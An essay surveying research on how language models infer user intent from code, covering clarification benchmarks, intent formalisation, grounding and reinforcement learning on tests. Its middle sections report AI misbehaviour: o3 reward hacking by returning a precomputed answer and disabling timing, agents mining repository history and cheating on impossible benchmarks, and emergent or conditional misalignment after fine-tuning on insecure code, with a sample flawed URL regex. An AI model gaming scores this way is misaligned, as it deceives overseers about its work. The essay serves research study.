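In *HumanEvalComm*, Wu and Fard (2024) rewrote the HumanEval problems to make them ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent, which gave 762 altered problems. For example, the original docstring for `incr_list` says "incremented by 1". The ambiguous version says "incremented by a number", and the incomplete version breaks off after "incremented". Wu and Fard told each model to write code or ask clarifying questions. GPT-3.5 asked questions 14% of the time, and DeepSeek Chat, which asked most often of the five models, did so 38% of the time. These figures may be too high, because they count any response without code as a question.

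A model is sometimes right not to ask for clarification. The ambiguous version of `incr_list` still includes an example in which [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4], so a model can sensibly infer that it should add 1.

Later tests used more capable models and longer tasks. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten 500 real reports of software problems, leaving out details such as error messages. Coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands, received either the full report or the short one. When the instructions allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions about 56% of the short reports. When the instructions called questions critical to success, it asked questions about 82% of the short reports and rarely asked any about the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions, whatever the instructions.

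In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three pieces of information from each of 419 programming problems. A model needed an average of 1.65 questions per problem to recover them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29, and 0.24 when it reasoned before answering. GPT-5 asked 0.70. Models were better at noticing a missing unit or a missing number of decimal places than at noticing a missing rule for breaking ties.

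Claude Sonnet 4.5 nevertheless solved 38.2% of the incomplete problems without reasoning, compared with 48.8% of the complete ones. Since it asked so few questions, it must have filled many of the gaps correctly, or the gaps didn't matter. The original problems are public, so it may also have seen some of them in training.

Some of the deletions don't seem to leave a gap. One problem asks for the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string, and the annotators removed only an example. The model's palindrome was too long, although the word "shortest" was still in the request. In another problem, the model started with an empty stack of cards, although the request still specified 100. In both cases the model missed something the user had written and didn't need to ask a question, so the benchmark probably makes models look somewhat worse at noticing gaps than they are.

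Later in 2026, the same group tested newer models on these problems and 80 complete ones (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *CONTRA*). Each model was set to low reasoning effort and could ask up to five questions. The table gives percentages, and the last column is for CONTRA, the group's method for choosing questions.

| Model | Needed questions it asked | Its questions that were needed | Needed questions asked with CONTRA |
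|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 14.3 | 20.6 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.1 | 59.3 | 36.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.0 | 41.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.8 | 44.7 | 44.3 |

CONTRA first has the model list every question it can think of, over several rounds. After about four rounds, all four models' lists contained most of the needed questions, along with many unnecessary ones. So the models could identify most of the gaps when told to look for them, but they were much worse at deciding, unprompted, that a gap was worth a question.

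CONTRA chooses among the questions by having the model write programs for two possible answers to each one. For example, if the question is whether capitals matter, three programs treat "ann" and "Ann" as the same name and three treat them as different. CONTRA runs all six on the same inputs and keeps the question only if the two groups reliably give different results. It also discards questions that the request already answers.

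Tests of coding ability can contain similar gaps by accident. *TestJack* (2026) found that 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark had requirements that the prompt didn't state and that most otherwise successful models didn't meet. A program that departs from the reference solution on such a task may still be based on a fair reading of the request.

A wrong guess can do more damage when an agent controls running systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes 69 families of tasks in deploying and operating software, with instructions that vary in how clearly they state the goal and identify what the agent should act on. When the target was unclear, agents often acted on the wrong one. They also responded only weakly to clues about how much an action could affect. People seldom tell an agent to be more careful when more is at stake, so this directly tests whether agents infer an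 unstated wish, and they did poorly.

### When every guess is the same

One way to find ambiguity in a request is to have a model answer it several times. In *ClarifyGPT*, Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023) generated several programs from each request and ran them on the same inputs. If the results differed, the model compared the programs and wrote a question about the difference. For the list of names, the question might be whether to ignore capitals. Ten people answered such questions, and GPT-4's score on a cleaned-up version of MBPP rose from 71.0% to 80.8%.

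ClarifyGPT can detect an unclear request only if the model's guesses vary. Richter and Papadakis (2026) found in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that they often don't. One MBPP problem asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number every time, so ClarifyGPT would treat the request as clear, even though the tests required the largest whole number.

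Richter and Papadakis report that models repeatedly produced the same wrong behaviour on over 10% of tasks in MBPP, 3% in HumanEval and 32% in LiveCodeBench, which has harder problems. On deliberately underspecified versions of MBPP, the rate rose to over 50%. Some of these cases, especially on the harder problems, could be consistent programming errors rather than misreadings. Others may be reasonable guesses, since "largest number" is at least as natural a reading as "largest whole number". But a user would see the same confident answer whether the guess was right or wrong.

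### Turning a request into something the user can check

Intent formalisation is the translation of an informal request into tests or conditions that a computer can check. The simplest form is a test with one input and its expected output, such as [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] and [1, 3, 4]. A postcondition is more general, because it states what must be true of the result for any input. For the user who wanted only the numbers that occur once, Lahiri gives a postcondition equivalent to this one:

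```
once = [n for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1]
assert set(result) == set(once)
```

The first line collects the numbers that occur once, and the second requires the result to contain those numbers and no others. [1, 2, 3, 4] fails because 2 occurs twice in the original list. But the condition also accepts [4, 3, 1], because a Python set ignores order, and [1, 1, 3, 4], because a set ignores repeats.

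Models can write conditions like this themselves. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023) shows two that GPT-4 wrote for an ambiguous docstring about duplicates, one for each reading. Both were faithful to the words, but only one matched what the developer wanted. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by models from natural-language descriptions caught one in eight bugs in a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. To catch a bug, the models had to work out from the description something that the code failed to do. This is good evidence that models can recover intent in the weakest sense, which is what a comment says the code should do.

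Someone has to ask the user about anything the description leaves out. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, does this with tests. It generates several programs, looks for inputs that give different outputs, and shows the user one of these inputs with a possible output. The user answers yes, no or undefined. A user who rejects `["ann", "Ann"]` as the output for `["ann", "Ann"]` tells TiCoder, without having to read any code, to ignore capitalization, and TiCoder discards the programs that treat the two names as different.

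In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems. TiCoder shares ClarifyGPT's weakness, because if every program treats capitals the same way, no test will prompt the user to say how capitals should be treated. The user supplies the missing information, so the improvement doesn't show that the model inferred it.

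### Insecure code and its author's purpose

The tests so far measure whether a model can work out what a user wants done. A different experiment suggests that models also associate a piece of code with the reasons someone might have for writing it.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming requests answered with insecure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and harmful responses to general prompts. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Researchers call it emergent misalignment because training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in unrelated areas.

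*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reproduces one of the dataset's roughly 6,000 examples. The user wants a script that fetches alerts from a web address, but only if the address is on an approved site. The code in the answer checks the address against the pattern `https://[\w-]+.mycompany.com`. In such patterns, a plain dot matches any character, so the check also accepts `https://evil-mycompany.com`, a different site that an attacker could register. The user didn't ask for this flaw, and the answer doesn't mention it.

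Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that neither dataset produced the same broad misalignment.

The teaching version added an educational context to the insecure examples, so the flaws alone can't explain the difference. The context changes the likely reason for writing the code. A teacher may need an example of a flaw, whereas someone who puts one into an ordinary script without warning is careless or means harm. If training on the second kind of example makes a model more like a malicious author in general, the model must already have associated insecure code, given without warning, with malice. That association is about the author's purpose as well as what the code does.

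Later experiments complicate this explanation. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on the teaching version still wrote insecure code about as often as the others. They also gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time when the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) was "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", while the original model gave none with the same prompt. If training had only taught the models that the code was harmless when a teacher asked for it, mentioning a class shouldn't have brought the misalignment back. The teaching context may have partly confined the bad behaviour to similar contexts.

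*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-4o after researchers fine-tuned it on insecure code and then tried to repair it with further fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but a system prompt about coding brought back substantial misalignment on two of the eight test questions. Both results suggest that the model learned when to behave badly as well as how, which doesn't require understanding anyone's purpose.

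Even if the models did connect insecure code with malice, they may not have learned the connection from code. Their pretraining also included ordinary prose, which could have taught them how attackers use security flaws and why people hide them. GPT-4o and the Qwen model had also gone through instruction tuning before Betley and colleagues fine-tuned them. Training on data other than code can also make models generally misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* includes about 5,000 examples of bad medical advice among the training sets it lists for producing this effect. According to *Follow the Gradient*, one proposed explanation is that general misalignment is an easier and more stable solution for a model to learn than misbehaving in only one area.

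To find out whether code pretraining matters here, researchers would have to vary the amount of code in pretraining and then fine-tune each model on the same insecure examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a similar design but varied what models read about AI instead of how much code they trained on. All four of its models became misaligned after fine-tuning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied pretraining in a small artificial world and describes the equivalent experiment in natural language as too expensive to run at a meaningful scale.

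### Knowing what the user wanted and doing something else

A model can also recognise an intention and not act on it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes many cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the problem. The cases come from METR's tests of AI models on software and research tasks.

In one task, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring software had already computed the correct answer to compare with o3's. o3's program searched for that answer and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled a step that the scoring software needed to measure the running time, so the program appeared almost infinitely fast. In the docstring, o3 wrote, "if we can see the pre-computed reference tensor we simply return it" (a tensor is an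 array of numbers). The docstring matched the code, but neither served the purpose of the request.

After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, though, it reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted. An answer given afterwards also doesn't prove that o3 was considering the user's intention while it planned. However, OpenAI gave METR a sample of o3's private reasoning from earlier runs, and in the flagged cases o3 discussed reward hacking openly in that reasoning, much as it did in its visible output.

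Stating the intention more clearly barely helped. On a task about speeding up a program, METR ran o3 20 times with each of several prompts and counted how often its first response included a plan to hack the score (MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, 2026, reproduces some of the results). o3 planned to hack in 16 runs with the original prompt, and in 19 when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. That is too small a difference to show that the request made hacking more likely, but the request clearly didn't prevent it. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to hack in 14 runs.

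The rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the task. METR found it in 0.7% of runs by an earlier version of o3 on one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set, where the model could see the whole scoring program. METR notes that o3 may have treated some tasks as games in which unconventional solutions were welcome. Training may have encouraged that, since reinforcement learning rewards whatever gets a high score. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who attempted its tasks, although they were paid more for higher scores.

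A model's failure to do what the user wanted is therefore weak evidence that it didn't know what the user wanted. Passing every test doesn't settle the question either, because the model may have understood only the tests. NIST, the US standards agency, describes other coding agents that searched a project's history for information about its later state, which could reveal how its programmers had fixed a bug. It also reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. NIST doesn't report whether those models recognised what the user wanted, but if misunderstanding were the main cause, the more capable models would probably cheat less.

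## How does code compare with other sources of grounding?

Commented code is one of several kinds of data that could connect a model's words to something outside the text. The table compares five of them. The amounts are examples, not totals.

| Source | What it pairs with language | What checks the pairing | What intent it can carry | How much data there is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | More language | Nothing outside the text | Any purpose or wish that people write down | Over 10 trillion tokens in a large corpus |
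| Human instructions and preferences | Example answers and rankings | A person's judgement | The task, its purpose and some unstated wishes | About 13,000 prompts with example answers for InstructGPT |
| Code with comments | Programs | A machine, if the programmer ran the program before publishing it | Mostly the function described | 52 billion characters of comments in StarCoder's data |
| Images or bodily action | Scenes, movements and their results | The world, through a camera or a body | What words refer to, and sometimes a visible goal | Billions of captioned images, but far less recorded action |
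| Feedback from running programs | Test results | A machine, during training | Whatever the tests check | Endless attempts, but a limited supply of good tests |

Human judgement says the most about what people want, but it is slow and expensive to collect, whereas commented code is plentiful.

### What text alone can teach

Code would matter more as a source of grounding if text alone taught a model nothing about the world. Colour is a good test of this because a model trained only on text gets no visual input. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) located 18 common English colour terms in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance reflects how different two colours look to people. They compared the similarities between these colours with those between the vectors for the same words in three text-only models.

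In both CIELAB and the model BERT, for example, violet was close to purple and lavender and far from olive and black. Overall agreement was modest, however. With the words placed in simple sentences, BERT's best rank correlation with CIELAB was 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. But counting which words appear within three places of each colour term gave 0.17, so a good part of the structure can be recovered just from which words people use together. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) notes that later studies reported related findings for other language models.

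Someone can know how colours or directions relate to each other without knowing which is which. A person lost in the woods knows that south is opposite north, but still needs to find one of them. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a language model could learn which is which from a few examples. Their prompts contained small grids of zeros with a single 1, each labelled with the 1's position, such as "northeast" for the top right corner. After seeing examples of some directions, such as north and east, the model had to name others, such as south and west. For colours, the prompts paired names with the numerical codes that computers use for them.

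GPT-3 might have memorized such pairs from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the grids and the colour space. This gave every word a new position but preserved the relations between the words. In a third version, they assigned the words at random. The table shows the percentage of unseen words that GPT-3 named correctly.

| Words | Normal | Rotated | Random | Guessing among the right kind of words |
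|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28 | 27 | 13 | 16 |
| Compass directions | 30 | 29 | 8 | 13 |
| Colours | 23 | 21 | 11 | Near 0 |

Rotation barely lowered the scores, so GPT-3 was using the relations between the words rather than memorized positions. The scores were still low, and the colour scoring was lenient, counting "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". The four smaller GPT-2 models did no better than guessing on directions.

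This suggests that code adds to what a model learns from text rather than teaching meaning from nothing. A model can learn from text how "increase" relates to "decrease", then learn from a few program outputs which of them `+` performs. The two sources overlap, though, because web text already includes many tables that match colour names to colour codes.

Larger models also encode more elaborate structure. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, gave seven open models unfinished sentences about 188 stars, constellations and other objects, such as "the closest constellation to X is". They fitted a linear map from the models' activations to positions in the sky, and predicted each object's position using a map fitted to the others. In six of the models, the median error at the best layers was between 12 and 21 degrees, which is about the radius of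 a typical constellation or slightly more.

The seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, did poorly on this test, yet it placed more than 70% of the objects within one degree when Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked it for coordinates. A poor result from the activations therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes language models that encoded the layout of an artificial space but largely failed to use it, so even a good result doesn't prove that a model uses what it encodes.

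### What images and bodies add

A reader of Goldberg's essay doubted that instructions could ever ground words like "floor" and "chair". A model can learn both words from video paired with speech. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Training moved the vector for a video frame closer to the vector for the words spoken at that moment, and further from the vectors for words spoken at other moments. Given one of 22 words and four pictures, the model chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

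Vong and colleagues also trained a model on the same frames and words, but mismatched, and it did little better than guessing, so the first model must have learned from the pairing itself. None of the experiments on comments mismatched comments and code from the start of training, so the evidence that pairing matters is much stronger for this child's video than for code. But all 22 words in the test were for things one can see, and the test didn't cover what anyone wanted.

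Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a far larger set of such recordings, made by implants that capture everything millions of people perceive and do throughout their lives. A model that learned to predict these recordings would link words to sights, sounds and movements in great detail. But it would still be learning from people's contact with the world rather than its own, as a text model does. They conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's words to refer to things. On their view, text, captioned images and lifetime recordings differ in how much information about the world they contain, not in kind.

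If so, images should help most when a model has little text. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas found this when they trained models with and without images on varying amounts of data (*Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, 2023). Images made word learning more efficient, but almost only when there was little data, and rich context from text sometimes cancelled the benefit. Commercial language models have plenty of text. An average American child has heard 10 to 50 million words by the age of five (Moore, *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, 2022), while GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens. Counting each token as a word, that is 6,000 to 30,000 times as many.

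Comparisons of large models show some advantage from images, but with weaker controls. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) tested spatial reasoning from written descriptions. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, which was trained on images, scored 42.1%, compared with 37.9% for the text-only model it was based on. For a larger pair, the scores were 45.5% and 42.6%. The paper attributes the difference to images, but the models trained on images also had more training overall. Ma and colleagues' comparison of models with and without code has the same problem. In contrast, *A failure of Imagination* reports that vision-language models fail to use their visual representations when they work with text.

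Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, studied which parts of a word's meaning text leaves out. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate 4,442 words on scales that people had also used, such as how pleasant a word is or how strongly it involves the legs. The table gives rank correlations between the models' ratings and the human ratings.

| What the models rated | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
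|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and ease of imagining (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Movement of feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Both models correlated above 0.90 with people on how pleasant words are. GPT-4 had also trained on images, and it improved most on the ratings most closely related to sight. This fits the idea that images helped, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't isolate the effect, because OpenAI had published little about how else the two models differed.

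Even good pictures leave out much of what a person learns by acting. Suppose someone points at a block in a tower and asks whether it can come out without the tower falling. Moore, who gives this example, expected a model trained on text and still images to answer questions like this poorly. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) found that representations learned from text, from images with language, and from acting in an environment were converging. That would make bodily experience less distinctive as a source of structure, but similar structure doesn't guarantee that a model can predict whether a particular tower will fall.

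### Learning from test results

In reinforcement learning on test results, a computer runs the model's programs while it trains. Suppose the request is "Return the largest even number", and developers have written two tests. `f([1, 4, 2])` should return 4, and `f([8, 3])` should return 8. One round of a common form of this training works like this:

1. The model reads the request and writes several programs, say eight.
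2. A computer runs each program on both tests, in an isolated environment where faulty code can't do any damage.
3. A program that passes both tests earns a reward of 1, and any other program earns 0.
4. The training software subtracts the average reward of the eight programs from each program's own reward.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters to make programs with a positive result more probable and programs with a negative result less probable.

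If three of eight programs pass, the average reward is 0.375. Each of the three gets +0.625, and each of the other five gets −0.375. Developers repeat this over many problems, often with an extra step that rescales the numbers.

If all eight programs fail, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from that round. The method therefore works only on problems the model can already solve some of the time, and that ability comes largely from earlier training on code and language. Feedback from running programs is thus more an addition to training on commented code than an alternative to it.

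Unlike a commented file, this feedback also lets the machine's behaviour affect what the model learns. Training on execution traces shows a model what other people's programs did, whereas this feedback depends on the program the model has just written. The feedback is sparse, however, because a pass or fail carries at most one bit of information about a whole program, while in pretraining every token contributes to the loss.

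The reward also depends on the tests, which may not match the request. Suppose one of the three successful programs was this:

```
def f(numbers):
    return max(numbers)
```

This program ignores the word "even" but passes because the largest number in both lists happens to be even. It gets the same +0.625 as the two correct programs, so training makes it more probable. It would fail a third test in which `f([4, 7])` should return 4. The average reward would then fall to 0.25, the correct programs would get +0.75 each, and this one would get −0.25.

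Running a program shows what it does, but the tests reflect the user's intent only as far as their author included it. Better tests reduce the gap between the reward and what the user wanted, but somebody has to think of them. None of these three tests covers an empty list, so training would reward a program equally whether it stops with an error on an empty list or returns `None`. The same gap allows reward hacking, as when o3 searched for an answer that METR's scoring software had already computed.

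### Is RLHF really the least interesting step?

Goldberg ranked RLHF below instructions and code, although he noted that it got the most attention. He thought it taught models how dialogue works and how to track information across a conversation, and he called it a way to train a model to "behave nicely" by demonstration. These claims are reasonable for training on example conversations but apply less well to preference ranking.

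People who rank a model's drafts can give it evidence about wishes that the request left out. Suppose a manager asks a model to tell her team that Friday's party is cancelled. One draft gives the news in a single cold sentence, and another adds an apology and says that the team can keep Friday afternoon free. Both do what she asked and would pass an automatic test for the word "cancelled", but a person might rank the second higher. Code comments rarely contain such wishes, and a test can check for one only after somebody has noticed it and worked out how to measure it.

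Preferences are therefore the most direct of the five sources of evidence about what people want, but they are not always reliable. Contractors rank answers to other people's requests and may prefer a persuasive answer to a correct one. By contrast, a program that returns the wrong number fails its test, however well the programmer explains it.

Like test results, rankings are a poor way to learn what words mean, because they can only be used to choose among answers the model already produces. Most of the model's knowledge of language therefore has to come from earlier training, as it probably did for InstructGPT.

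However, *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which fine-tuning models on a small number of human ratings of how words relate to the senses and movement substantially improved the models' own ratings.

Goldberg's order is therefore defensible as an account of how models learn to connect words with operations, since code offers far more examples of that than rankings do. But RLHF should come above code for teaching models what people want. Goldberg was ordering the steps by how interesting he found them, and he might accept both points.

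### Purposes that code covers poorly

Programs often use words for things outside the computer. A social network's code might include the line `friends.append(user)`, which adds an item to a list. Running it shows what `append` does, but the result would be the same if the list were named `enemies`. Execution can ground "add", "list" and "remove", but it connects "friend" only to a stored record.

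Physical purposes have the same problem. A heating program may switch on a boiler when the temperature falls below 18 degrees, but it contains only a number and a command. Nothing in the program connects the number with feeling cold, or explains why someone with a new baby would want a higher setting. Simulations and games are a partial exception, because running them shows how a simplified world behaves. A model that learned from such runs might predict whether Moore's tower would fall, if the programmer got the physics right.

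Social purposes tend to disappear when programmers turn them into rules. Suppose the owner of a small shop wants customers to pay on time without feeling insulted, and her software sends a reminder after 30 days. The programmer will probably mention the 30 days in a comment, but is much less likely to mention that the owner would never want to chase a regular customer whose husband has just died. If she later asks an AI assistant to write the reminders, she will expect it to know such things, which it would have to learn from ordinary prose or from people's reactions to its drafts.

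Models still seem to have trouble using emotional meaning after training on all of these kinds of text. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list properties or situations that came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. The best model's answers had an average correlation of about 0.37 with people's answers, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models' answers weren't reliably closer to people's.

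The models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them directly how strongly nouns related to emotion, morality, touch and other dimensions. The best correlation was then about 0.76, compared with 0.89 between people. The models had much of the knowledge but didn't use it unprompted, just as programming models could list most of the questions they needed to ask only when told to look for them. The experiment tested finished models, so it can't show how much code, images or RLHF contributed to either result. It suggests that a model may need practice in applying what it knows about feelings when nobody mentions them, and training on functions with docstrings provides very little of this practice.
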